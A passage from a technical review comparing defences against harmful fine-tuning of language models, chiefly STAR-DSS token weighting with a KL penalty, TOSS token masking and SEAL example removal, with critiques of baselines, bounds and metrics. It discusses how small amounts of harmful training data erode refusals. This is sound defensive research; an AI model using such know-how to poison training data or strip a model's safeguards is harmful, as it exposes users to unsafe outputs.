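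The first term is ordinary token downweighting with $w = V_k$. The second term depends only on how far the model's probabilities have moved from the aligned model's at that position, not on which token comes next in the training data, so it can't be written as a token weight. When $V_k$ is near 1, the loss is close to standard SFT. When it is near 0, the model learns little from the training token, and the penalty pulls its probabilities back towards the aligned model's.

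Suppose a response has 15 tokens. The first chunk is harmless, the second turns harmful after three tokens, and the third is harmful throughout. Training has been running for a while, so the model has already drifted. The losses and divergences below are sums over each chunk's five tokens, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Chunk | $V_k$ | Ordinary loss | KL divergence | Weighted loss | KL penalty | Total |
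|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.95 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.75 | 0.02 | 4.77 |
| Turns harmful | 0.40 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 0.45 | 4.45 |
| Harmful | 0.05 | 15 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.89 |
| Whole response | – | 30 | 4.7 | 9.50 | 1.61 | 11.11 |

In standard SFT, the harmful chunk supplies half of the loss. Here it supplies 8% of the weighted loss (0.75 of 9.50 units), and the KL penalty on that chunk is larger than its weighted loss. Removal would delete the whole response, including its eight harmless tokens, because the final score is far below 0.5. The weighting works least well on the middle chunk, where two harmful tokens share a score with three harmless ones and so keep 40% of their normal weight.

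At the first update the fine-tuned and aligned models are identical, so every $D_t$ is zero, the penalty has no gradient, and the token weights alone determine the step. This improves on the five-token constraint, in which every weight starts at 1 and falls only after the model has changed.

### Results against removal

The main experiments fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Both methods use the 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 as the guardrail. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model scores 75.45% for safety on HEx-PHI and 90.19% on AdvBench. The table gives safety scores and, where the data include mathematics, GSM8K accuracy.

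| Training data | HEx-PHI: removal | HEx-PHI: STAR-DSS | AdvBench: removal | AdvBench: STAR-DSS | GSM8K: removal | GSM8K: STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 56.36 | 72.12 | 79.23 | 89.42 | – | – |
| Harmful plus trusted safe data | 91.52 | 93.03 | 99.23 | 99.62 | – | – |
| GSM8K with 5% harmful | 41.82 | 85.45 | 55.19 | 95.00 | 34.65 | 36.39 |
| GSM8K, harmful and safe data, 9:1:1 | 83.33 | 86.06 | 94.23 | 97.50 | 35.56 | 35.10 |

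Peng and colleagues summarise the harmful-only result as a 20.41% improvement over removal. This is the average of two relative gains, 28% on HEx-PHI (15.8 percentage points) and 13% on AdvBench (10.2 percentage points).

Wholly harmful data are a poor test of whether partial weighting is worthwhile, because they contain no task for the model to learn and removal can't lose anything useful. A provider that rejected the upload and returned the original model would score higher than both methods. The removal run is also much shorter. It trains only on the 3% of examples that the guardrail missed, while STAR-DSS trains on the full dataset, so with the same number of passes, removal makes about one thirty-third as many updates.

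The most striking result is on GSM8K with 5% harmful data, where STAR-DSS beat removal by 43.6 points on HEx-PHI and 39.8 on AdvBench, and its mathematics accuracy was 1.7 points higher. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 500 would be harmful, and removal with a guardrail that misses 3% of them would leave about 15. Yet safety after removal fell to 41.82%, from the original 75.45%. The few remaining harmful examples may have caused the drop, or the mathematics data alone may have weakened the refusals, as benign data did in the 2023 experiments. A run on GSM8K with no harmful examples would show which explanation is right, but the tables don't include one. If the mathematics data caused the drop, removal would not have prevented it even with a perfect guardrail.

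The advantage nearly disappears once the provider adds trusted safe data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals and other safe responses. On the 9:1:1 mixture, the HEx-PHI gap is 2.7 points, or nine of the 330 requests. This is about one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent, so it could be chance. The AdvBench gap of 3.3 points is less likely to be chance, but removal was slightly more accurate on GSM8K. The tables give one figure per condition and no spread across training runs, so gaps this small could also reflect variation between runs.

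A separate test varies the fraction of harmful data, with safe data making up the rest. STAR-DSS scored between 92.42% and 93.94% on HEx-PHI for every harmful fraction from 0% to 80%, and fell to 72.12% only when there was no safe data. A modest amount of refusal data thus protects the model about as well as a large amount.

### The role of the KL penalty

STAR-DSS still uses flagged examples. Their prompts are usually harmful requests, and the aligned model would mostly begin its response with a refusal. At the first response token, the penalty compares the probabilities of the model being fine-tuned with those of the aligned model, so each flagged example works somewhat like a refusal example, with the aligned model supplying the answer. Removing the examples discards these prompts and leaves nothing in the remaining data to reinforce refusal.

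The results fit this explanation well. Moving from the first mathematics mixture to the one with trusted safe data raised removal's HEx-PHI score by 41.5 points and STAR-DSS's by only 0.6, as expected if STAR-DSS already had a substitute for safe data. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the harmful fraction also rose from 5% to about 9%, but that should have made removal worse.

The direct test would be to keep the weights and set $\lambda$ to zero. The team varied $\lambda$ on GSM8K with 5% harmful data, but the smallest value in the table is 0.25:

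| Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 41.82 | 55.19 | 34.65 |
| STAR-DSS, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 82.12 | 94.04 | 35.56 |
| STAR-DSS, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 85.45 | 95.00 | 36.39 |
| STAR-DSS, $\lambda = 1$ | 83.94 | 94.04 | 35.33 |
| STAR-DSS, $\lambda = 2$ | 71.21 | 82.12 | 35.86 |

If safety stayed near 80% at $\lambda = 0$, the weights would explain most of the improvement, whereas a fall to about 42%, as with removal, would mean that most of it came from the penalty. Safety hardly changes between $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$, but a short calculation shows why this could happen even if the penalty produced the whole improvement.

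Consider one position by itself. Let $q$ be the aligned model's probability for the training token and $p$ the fine-tuned model's. The weighted loss pushes $p$ up, and the penalty pushes back once $p$ exceeds $q$. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives the point where they balance:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{V}{\lambda(1-V)\,p}$$

For an affirmative opening token with $q = 0.018$ and a score of 0.02, the probability settles at 0.063 when $\lambda$ is 0.25, at 0.044 when it is 0.5 and at 0.026 when it is 2. Refusal remains the likely answer at all these values. With no penalty, the probability keeps rising towards 1, however slowly. In a real model other tokens change the same parameters, so these figures are not predictions of actual probabilities. They show that a penalty of 0.25 is already strong for a confidently flagged token, and that the tested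 range is too narrow to separate the two parts of the loss.

Peng and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on the same test scores that they used to compare their method with removal. They chose 0.5 because performance peaked there, and the table's row for 0.5 is identical to the headline result for this setting. This may have added a few points to the gap, but it can't explain the gap, since even the worst value of $\lambda$ beats removal by 29 points on HEx-PHI.

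Neither term of the objective obviously explains some of the gains. After fine-tuning on wholly harmful data with STAR-DSS, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.00% on HEx-PHI, compared with 61.82% for the original model. The penalty is smallest when the fine-tuned model matches the original, and the weighted loss still slightly rewards harmful answers, so nothing in the objective rewards refusing more often than the original does. Peng and colleagues take such results as support for their theory, but fine-tuning or the evaluation seems to affect the scores in a way the theory leaves out.

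A fairer comparison would give removal the same penalty. The developer would drop the cross-entropy loss on flagged examples and keep the KL term on their tokens, which amounts to rounding every $V$ to 0 or 1. If this matched STAR-DSS, partial weights would be unnecessary. Using one score for the whole response would test whether scoring by chunk helps. *DataShield* (2026) includes another useful control, which removes or masks as much data at random as the proposed method does by design. Random weights with the same average as the STAR scores would show how much protection comes from learning less.

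### Guardrail errors, chunk size and cost

STAR-DSS seems to depend much less on the guardrail's accuracy than removal does. These are the safety scores of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after fine-tuning on harmful data only, with the share of PureBad examples that each guardrail misses:

| Guardrail | Missed | HEx-PHI: removal | HEx-PHI: STAR-DSS | AdvBench: removal | AdvBench: STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
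| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 3% | 56.36 | 72.12 | 79.23 | 89.42 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 3% | – | 72.12 | – | 85.58 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 15% | – | 69.09 | – | 87.88 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 18% | 40.61 | 75.45 | 56.35 | 90.19 |

In these figures, the guardrail with the highest miss rate gave the safest model, although Peng and colleagues write that the safety of STAR-DSS correlates with the guardrail's miss rate. They also contrast a fall of 22.88 points for removal with one of 3.84 for STAR-DSS. Removal's fall comes from replacing the small Granite model with the large Llama Guard, while the 3.84 points separate the two Granite models, which miss the same share of examples. When the small Granite model is replaced with the large Llama Guard, STAR-DSS gains 0.77 points on AdvBench, so the published comparison understates the advantage of STAR-DSS.

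This robustness has two plausible explanations. Graded weights give less influence to harmful responses that only narrowly pass the guardrail, and the KL penalty on the other harmful examples can undo some of what the model learns from the missed ones. The penalty seems more important here. With the large Llama Guard, the model trained with STAR-DSS had exactly the same safety scores as the original model on both tests and an MMLU score within 0.1 points of the original, so fine-tuning had apparently changed it very little.

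False positives have had less testing. GSM8K is easy for a guardrail because its questions about prices and distances look nothing like harmful requests. Developers are more likely to see false positives in medical advice or computer security, where useful answers discuss dangerous things, and Peng and colleagues' main experiments include no dataset of this kind. If a guardrail gave a benign chunk a score of 0.3, STAR-DSS would keep part of the chunk's training signal, but the KL penalty would also resist the change the developer wanted.

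Scoring partial responses is most clearly useful for mixed-content data, where harmless-sounding text around a harmful answer causes the guardrail to misclassify the response. In one test on such data, removal scored 3.63% on HEx-PHI, while STAR-DSS scored 70.91%. The team used the same kind of data to compare chunk sizes, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. On HEx-PHI, scoring after every token gave 73.64%, chunks of five gave 70.60%, and chunks of fifteen gave 65.15%. The pattern was less regular on AdvBench, with 86.92% for single tokens, 82.88% for chunks of five, 84.23% for chunks of ten and 81.54% for chunks of fifteen. Smaller chunks probably help, but larger ones keep most of the protection.

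Scoring in chunks of five tokens is a compromise to save computing time. On eight Nvidia A40 graphics processors, the smaller Granite model took 1.20 minutes to score 100 GSM8K examples token by token and 0.25 minutes in chunks of five. At those rates, scoring the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training examples would take an hour and a half token by token or about 19 minutes in chunks. With the larger Granite model, it would take more than four hours or about 50 minutes. The scores depend only on the data, so the developer computes them once and stores them. Removing risky examples also requires running the guardrail on every example, but STAR-DSS additionally needs the aligned model's probabilities during training.

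### What the safety bound proves

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(\pi)$ be the probability that a model $\pi$ answers harmfully, averaged over prompts. Then

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{aligned}}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}} + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two models over whole responses that the fine-tuned model generates. The last term, $\delta$, is the guardrail's worst-case rate of passing a harmful chunk.

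The first two terms on the right are already a valid bound without $\delta$. They follow from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a small KL divergence. The inequality holds for any two models, regardless of how they were trained. Adding the guardrail's error rate loosens the bound and doesn't show that the guardrail's scores help. Any method that keeps the model close to its starting point has the same guarantee.

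To connect the bound to STAR-DSS, the proof needs to show that training makes $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ small. It uses this inequality:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\lambda \cdot \min_k (1 - V_k)}$$

The denominator contains the smallest value of $1 - V_k$ in the data. Since the penalty is nearly switched off on safe chunks, one chunk with a score near 1 makes the denominator nearly zero. The 15-token example above has a loss of 11.11 and a smallest $1 - V_k$ of 0.05. If those values were typical, the limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ would be $11.11 / (0.5 \times 0.05) \approx 444$, and the model's harm rate would be bounded at about 30 above the aligned model's. A harm rate is a probability and can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The bound is even looser on ordinary task data such as GSM8K, where scores are close to 1 throughout.

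The inequality also mixes two kinds of text. The training loss measures divergence after prefixes from the user's data, while $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ concerns prefixes that the fine-tuned model generates. A model could stay close to the aligned model on the training text and still move away from it on other text.

The guardrail term has a similar problem. STAR-DSS computes its scores deterministically, so the guardrail either passes a particular chunk or doesn't, and one missed harmful chunk is enough to make the worst-case rate 1. An average, such as the 3% miss rate on PureBad, may not be a valid substitute, because the proof applies the rate to the fine-tuned model's own answers, where the guardrail may miss harm much more or less often than in the training data. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for the KL penalty, but the evidence for STAR-DSS's safety has to come from the experiments.

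### Re-runs in 2026

Two later papers by other teams compare their own defences with STAR-DSS. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, while *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) updates all the parameters. Both use 1,000 training examples, of which 10% are harmful in the results below. The tasks are GSM8K, SST2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) and AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic). Harm is the percentage of answers that a classifier labels unsafe.

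| Team and model | Task | Harm: SFT | Harm: STAR-DSS | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B | SST2 | 11.40 | 1.20 | 92.43 | 85.78 |
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B | AGNEWS | 14.30 | 1.60 | 83.00 | 72.10 |
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 12.30 | 1.70 | 72.10 | 73.70 |
| Zhang, Qwen2.5-7B | SST2 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 94.61 | 93.12 |
| Zhang, Mistral-7B | SST2 | 49.40 | 7.40 | 95.18 | 60.78 |
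| Liu, Llama-3-8B | SST2 | 34.20 | 18.90 | 94.50 | 95.07 |
| Liu, Llama-3-8B | AGNEWS | 31.00 | 16.90 | 90.30 | 89.20 |
| Liu, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 27.60 | 16.80 | 64.70 | 57.10 |
| Liu, Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 27.30 | 10.00 | 77.00 | 80.20 |
| Liu, Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 27.30 | 20.00 | 90.70 | 90.80 |

STAR-DSS reduced harm in every row, which supports the basic safety finding on larger models and new tasks. The reduction ranged from almost 90% in Zhang and colleagues' Llama runs to about a quarter on Qwen2.5-14B. Neither team's main comparison includes using a guardrail to remove risky examples, so these results show that STAR-DSS is better than no defence, but not whether it is better than filtering on these models.

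The accuracy results give less support to Peng and colleagues' claim that the method preserves task performance. Mistral-7B lost 34 points on SST2. The two teams also disagree about which tasks lose accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found losses of 7 and 11 points on the two classification tasks and none on mathematics. With Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse. Task features alone, such as the short answers in SST2, therefore can't explain the losses. The training method, the guardrail and the value of $\lambda$ could all affect accuracy.

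These losses also occur on clean data, so harmful training examples aren't the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured 84.75% accuracy on clean SST2 data with STAR-DSS and 92.43% with standard SFT. Liu and colleagues measured 59.80% and 67.20% on clean GSM8K data. STAR-DSS should be almost the same as standard SFT on data that the guardrail scores as safe, so either the guardrail gave many benign tokens scores well below 1, or the re-runs differed from standard SFT in some other way. Publishing the average guardrail score on each clean dataset would help settle this.

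The competing defences also rank differently across the studies. In Liu and colleagues' GSM8K test on Llama-3-8B, the five-token constraint allowed about as much harm as STAR-DSS (17.60% against 16.80%) and gave accuracy 10.5 points higher. In Peng and colleagues' tests, however, the constraint severely reduced mathematics performance.

The learning rate matters at least as much as the choice of defence in some of these runs. Liu and colleagues' default is $5 \times 10^{-6}$. At a tenth of that rate, standard SFT produced 14.80% harmful answers and STAR-DSS 14.60%, although both models learned much less mathematics. At ten times the default, standard SFT produced 43.20% harmful answers and STAR-DSS 29.80%, but accuracy fell below 9% for both.

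STAR-DSS also gave less protection against harmful requests from other sources. Liu and colleagues took their harmful training examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, and used its held-out questions for their main safety test. STAR-DSS reduced harm by 10.8 points on that test, but by only 4.3 points on HarmBench and 5.2 on SORRY-Bench, two independently written sets of harmful requests. This is consistent with the KL penalty preserving refusals mainly for prompts like the flagged ones, though several other defences in the same test showed a similar decline.

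## Masking tokens chosen by two reference models

STAR-DSS combines fractional token weights with a KL penalty, so it is hard to tell what finer selection achieves by itself. TOSS, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses neither. It scores every response token with two reference models, masks the 10% with the highest scores and trains on the rest at full weight. In the team's experiments, this produced models that were much safer and better at the task than those trained after removing whole examples. But the removal baseline could delete only about half of the harmful examples, and most of the safety results are win rates against an unsafe opponent.

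### Scoring a token

Both reference models start as copies of the aligned model. The team fine-tunes one copy on harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other on a sample of good task data. Each copy then gives a probability to every response token in the developer's dataset. A token's score is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the harmful model, which equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

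$$S_t = -\log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \log \pi_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here are two tokens with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability: harmful model | Probability: task model | Loss: harmful model | Loss: task model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", at the start of an answer to a harmful request | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
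| "42", in the answer to a maths problem | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.22 | −1.39 |

"Sure" is eight times as likely under the harmful model, while "42" is four times as likely under the task model. With a cut-off of 1.5, TOSS would mask "Sure" and keep "42".

The score measures how much the two models' predictions differ, which is not quite the same as harm. Both models predict each token from the ones before it, so halfway through harmful instructions the next word may be easy for either to predict. If they gave it probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the word's score would be only 0.06 and TOSS would probably keep it. Words kept this way would still train the model to continue harmful text once it has begun. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the mask covers some opening words, phrases such as "breaking safe" in the middle of a response, and some words that look harmless.

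TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together, so it can mask much of one response and nothing in another. Harmful responses lost a far larger share of their tokens than benign ones, and many benign responses lost almost none. A variant that masked the same share of every response was substantially less safe, because it left many harmful tokens in place and masked benign ones instead.

TOSS masks individual tokens instead of removing whole examples, but the mask is still binary. With a cut-off of 1.5, a token that scores 1.49 keeps its full weight in training and one that scores 1.51 gets none. A response that loses 40% of its tokens has less influence than before, but each remaining token keeps its full weight. The share of tokens to mask is also fixed in advance, so TOSS masks 10% of them whether the dataset is clean or wholly harmful.

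### Refining the harmful reference model

TOSS-Pro improves the harmful reference model by training it on examples from the developer's own dataset. In each round, the current pair of models scores every token. The method then collects the examples containing the highest-scoring tokens, in order of token score, until it has a fixed number of distinct examples. It adds these to the harmful training set and fine-tunes the harmful model again. After the last round, the updated harmful model and the unchanged task model compute the final mask.

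Two rounds of refinement raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on HEx-PHI from 87.54 to 91.13 and then to 93.79. Adding randomly chosen examples instead gave 87.37, so the gain came from the choice of examples, not from extra training. Refining the task model in the same way did not help.

One very high-scoring token is enough to bring a whole example into the harmful training set. This works well when the dataset contains thousands of harmful examples, as it did here. With only a few, the method would have to add benign examples to fill its fixed quota, and the "harmful" model would start to learn the task. The tests on benign data and on other harmful fractions include TOSS but not TOSS-Pro, so this risk is untested.

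### SEAL as the removal baseline

The main competitor is SEAL, which removes whole examples but begins with graded weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, look for the example weights $\sigma_i$ that would give a fine-tuned model the lowest loss on a separate set of trusted data:

$$\min_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\sigma); z_j^{\text{safe}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\sigma) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

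Here $z_i$ is one of the $N$ fine-tuning examples, $z_j^{\text{safe}}$ is one of the $M$ trusted examples, and $\ell$ is the average loss per response token. The problem is bilevel because evaluating any set of weights requires first solving the inner fine-tuning problem. SEAL approximates the solution by updating the model and the weights together in small steps.

SEAL then ranks the examples by weight, keeps the top share and trains on those equally. If three examples had learned weights of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 and SEAL kept two, it would train equally on the first two and drop the third. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, a 2026 paper with its own selection method, uses SEAL as a baseline in the same way. Fine-tuning with the learned weights would directly test partial weighting, but Shen and colleagues didn't report such a test.

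The ranking is also cruder in practice than you would expect from the formula. To save memory, Shen and colleagues mostly use a variant that lowers an example's score more when its loss is higher. The model that computes this loss trains almost entirely on the trusted data, which in the main experiments consisted of ordinary answers from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset. A low rank therefore mostly means that an example doesn't look like SlimOrca. Shen and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked examples as either harmful or low in quality, so some of the data SEAL deletes is poor but not harmful.

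### Results on a mixed dataset

Both teams train on RedOrca, which combines 90,000 SlimOrca examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Li and colleagues use a discard ratio of 10% for every selection method, so TOSS removes 10% of the tokens and SEAL removes 10% of the examples. DSIR, another removal method, keeps the examples whose word patterns most resemble trusted data. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o determines the win rates by comparing each model's answers with those of the standard SFT model. The HH test consists of safety-related prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The harmfulness grade is an average on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

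| Method | HH win rate | HEx-PHI win rate | SlimOrca win rate | HEx-PHI ASR | HEx-PHI harmfulness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 50 | 50 | 50 | 86.96 | 4.18 |
| Random token mask | 52.50 | 65.03 | 47.97 | 82.72 | 3.52 |
| DSIR | 67.38 | 60.83 | 53.81 | 73.03 | 4.37 |
| SEAL | 58.20 | 68.83 | 57.41 | 73.93 | 3.02 |
| TOSS | 88.82 | 87.54 | 68.37 | 54.54 | 2.72 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.85 | 93.79 | 68.85 | 43.63 | 2.09 |

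TOSS did better than SEAL on every measure. In direct comparisons with SEAL, its win rates were 84.54 on HH, 78.28 on HEx-PHI and 63.96 on SlimOrca. TOSS wrongly refused 0.95% of the SlimOrca prompts, compared with 1.19% for standard SFT, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

The control, masking a random 10% of tokens, raised the HEx-PHI win rate by 15 points, and SEAL scored less than 4 points higher than this random mask. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same mask scored 49.16, so some of the 15 points may be chance variation between training runs. The gap between TOSS and the random mask is much too large to be chance variation, and it also appears in the ASR.

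Deleting a tenth of the examples with SEAL prevented most of the drop on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but left most of the damage to refusals. Standard SFT cut the TruthfulQA score from 47.12 to 15.91. The score was 42.11 with SEAL and 45.78 with TOSS.

### The limit on removal

RedOrca has 112,000 examples, so a 10% limit lets SEAL delete 11,200. Even with a perfect ranking, 10,800 of the 22,000 harmful examples would remain and make up 10.7% of the remaining data. The 2023 attack showed that 100 harmful examples can be enough to destroy a model's refusals. The comparison therefore can't show how well removal works when every flagged example can be deleted.

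The limit on TOSS may be looser, because 10% of the tokens can cover more than 10% of the examples. If harmful responses are on average less than about 45% as long as benign ones, they contain less than a tenth of the dataset's tokens, and TOSS could in principle mask all of those tokens. The paper gives no average lengths, and the responses it prints vary too much in length to show whether harmful responses are that short.

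But the limit doesn't seem to be the main reason for SEAL's poor results. In experiments on the same dataset and model, Shen and colleagues removed 20% of the examples, or 22,400, just enough to delete all the harmful ones. SEAL's win rates were 60.22 on HH and 69.29 on HEx-PHI, barely higher than the 58.20 and 68.83 that Li and colleagues measured with half the limit. The two teams used different GPT-4 models as judges and slightly different training settings, so the comparison is approximate. Still, if the limit had been the main obstacle, doubling it should have helped much more. SEAL's ranking probably left many harmful examples in the training set in both cases.

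Li and colleagues also varied the harmful fraction while keeping the discard ratio at 10%. The second column shows the share of harmful examples that would remain after removal if the ranking were perfect.

| Harmful examples before removal | Least possible after removal | HH: SEAL | HH: TOSS | HEx-PHI: SEAL | HEx-PHI: TOSS | SlimOrca: SEAL | SlimOrca: TOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 67.17 | 76.54 | 63.37 | 69.71 | 54.05 | 65.79 |
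| 50% | 44% | 61.94 | 81.15 | 65.17 | 69.35 | 52.49 | 65.67 |
| 70% | 67% | 57.99 | 78.18 | 59.93 | 69.48 | 51.30 | 64.48 |

These runs make the problem worse, because the limit is even further below the amount of harmful data. With 70% harmful examples, at least two-thirds of the data SEAL keeps must be harmful. TOSS can't mask most of the harmful tokens either, and its lead on HEx-PHI is 4 to 10 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment. A fairer test would raise the limit along with the harmful fraction.

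Training a reference model on only the 90,000 SlimOrca examples would help more than any of these. The team built the dataset from two known sources, so it could easily have done this, and the result would show what removal achieves with a perfect detector. If TOSS matched or beat that model, token selection would have a clear advantage. If TOSS did much worse, that would mean SEAL was a weak baseline. A guardrail model would also have been a stronger practical baseline, since the best ones in Peng and colleagues' experiments missed only 3% of a harmful dataset.

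### The same score applied to whole examples

SEAL and TOSS use different scores, so comparing them can't show whether an improvement comes from better scores or from selecting tokens instead of whole examples. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the TOSS scores over each response and removed the examples with the highest averages. This version did substantially worse than masking individual tokens. Because both versions use the same two reference models, this comparison is the paper's best evidence that selecting tokens itself helps.

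The removal limit applies here too, so at a discard ratio of 10%, at least 10,800 harmful examples stay in the data at full weight, however good the scores are. Averaging token scores also hides short dangerous passages. If 5 tokens in a 100-token response score 3 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.15, and the example would rank below a response whose tokens all score 0.2. Ranking each example by its highest-scoring tokens would avoid this.

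TOSS also beat SEAL at every discard ratio tested. That experiment relaxes the limit, but SEAL scores the data differently. The whole-example version uses the same score as TOSS but lacks a comparable limit, so running it at 20% or more would address both problems.

Shen and colleagues' tests on Merlinite-7B, which is derived from Mistral-7B, show why such a run would also need a random control. When they kept 80% of the examples, SEAL raised the average win rate on the safety tests by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on which model learned the ranking, and random removal raised it by 5.0. When they kept 20%, the gains were 14.5 or 14.2 points with SEAL and 15.2 with random removal. Random removal doesn't change the proportion of harmful examples, so its gain must come from training less.

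### Mathematics and benign data

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 45,000 mathematics examples and 11,000 harmful ones. TOSS scored 62.97% on GSM8K, SEAL 60.62% and standard SFT 58.59%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so TOSS answered about 31 more correctly than SEAL, a small lead for one training run. The safety gap was much larger, with HEx-PHI win rates of 93.18 for TOSS and 53.04 for SEAL, but SEAL again had to leave almost half of the harmful examples in the data.

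The paper attributes better task performance to useful tokens that TOSS keeps but that are lost when whole examples are removed. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why TOSS also beats standard SFT, which keeps every token. Some tokens may be bad training material. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) argue that even good examples contain redundant or uninformative phrases, and that continued training on them can reduce task performance. When Li and colleagues scored tokens with the task model alone, task performance improved but safety did not.

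Results on benign data support this explanation. The team combined the 90,000 SlimOrca examples with 400 identity-shifting examples and other benign examples known to weaken safety. Standard SFT is again the opponent, with its score fixed at 50:

| Test | Win rate: SEAL | Win rate: TOSS |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 51.82 | 57.55 |
| HEx-PHI | 55.57 | 55.75 |
| SlimOrca | 52.38 | 60.57 |

TOSS improved the task win rate by more than 10 points, although the dataset had no openly harmful answers to mask. It probably did so by skipping tokens that were atypical of the task. The task reference model gives TOSS an advantage here because it was trained on data from OpenOrca, the larger collection from which SlimOrca derives.

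TOSS led SEAL by almost 6 points on HH, but the two differed by only 0.18 points on HEx-PHI, which is less than one of the 330 prompts. These results are weak support for the claim that safety damage in benign data comes from particular tokens and requires token-level selection. If that fully explained the damage, TOSS should have had a clear lead on both tests.

SEAL's own test on benign data gave similarly small differences. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing 10% of the examples with SEAL gave a HEx-PHI score of 52.58, slightly below the 53.48 from random removal. A second paper called *DataShield*, from June 2026, removed the riskiest 20% of benign instruction data and found that the damage from such data varies greatly between models. In its comparison, methods that rank examples by the model's internal representations protected refusals better overall than the other approaches.

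### Win rates and attack success rates

TOSS's win rates are high largely because the model it is compared with is so unsafe. On HEx-PHI, TOSS won 87.54% of comparisons, but its ASR was still 54.54%, and TOSS-Pro's was 43.63%. On the HH test, TOSS won 88.82% of comparisons, but its ASR was still 78.90%, down from 96.25% for standard SFT.

The difference is clearest in a test of unseen harm. Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the harmful reference data, then added harmful privacy examples to the fine-tuning set. TOSS won 90.80% of the HEx-PHI comparisons. Its ASR was 53.03%, against 87.57% for standard SFT. TOSS therefore won on about 300 of the 330 prompts but refused only 155. Even if it won every time it refused, it must also have won at least about 145 of the 175 comparisons in which it didn't refuse.

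Some of those 175 answers were probably harmless. The team computed ASR by keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. In one printed example, the TOSS model answered a request about lacing food with drugs by saying "Oh no, little one!" and suggesting games instead. SlimOrca contains many answers written as if for a child, so fine-tuning may have changed the style of refusals, in which case keyword matching would overstate the harm. Other answers were plainly harmful. For example, the TOSS model listed places to find violent content, while the TOSS-Pro model refused the same request.

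The harmfulness grades are useful here because the language model that assigns them reads the whole answer. In the unseen-category test, the average grade was 2.40 for TOSS and 4.17 for standard SFT. If every answer had received either 1 or 5, these averages would correspond to 35% and 79% harmful answers. The true shares depend on how many answers received middle grades, but TOSS clearly left the model safer than standard SFT did, though still not safe.

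These measures can also rank methods differently. DSIR had a lower ASR than the random mask but a worse harmfulness grade, worse even than that of standard SFT. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, refinement with TOSS-Pro raised the HEx-PHI win rate from 69.90 to 74.43 and improved the grade from 2.43 to 2.06, while the ASR stayed at about 59%.

The test of unseen harm is also limited because the published figures combine all eleven HEx-PHI categories. Good results on the familiar categories could therefore hide a failure on privacy. Separate results for the privacy prompts would show whether the reference model had generalised.

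### Weak reference models and cost

The quality of the mask depends heavily on the harmful reference model. Li and colleagues trained three versions for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples:

| Harmful examples | HEx-PHI: TOSS | HEx-PHI: TOSS-Pro | SlimOrca: TOSS | SlimOrca: TOSS-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 69 | 74.43 | 57.29 | 60.73 |
| 1,000 | 55.96 | 74.11 | 53.47 | 56.80 |
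| 500 | 43.81 | 73.87 | 50.12 | 59.45 |

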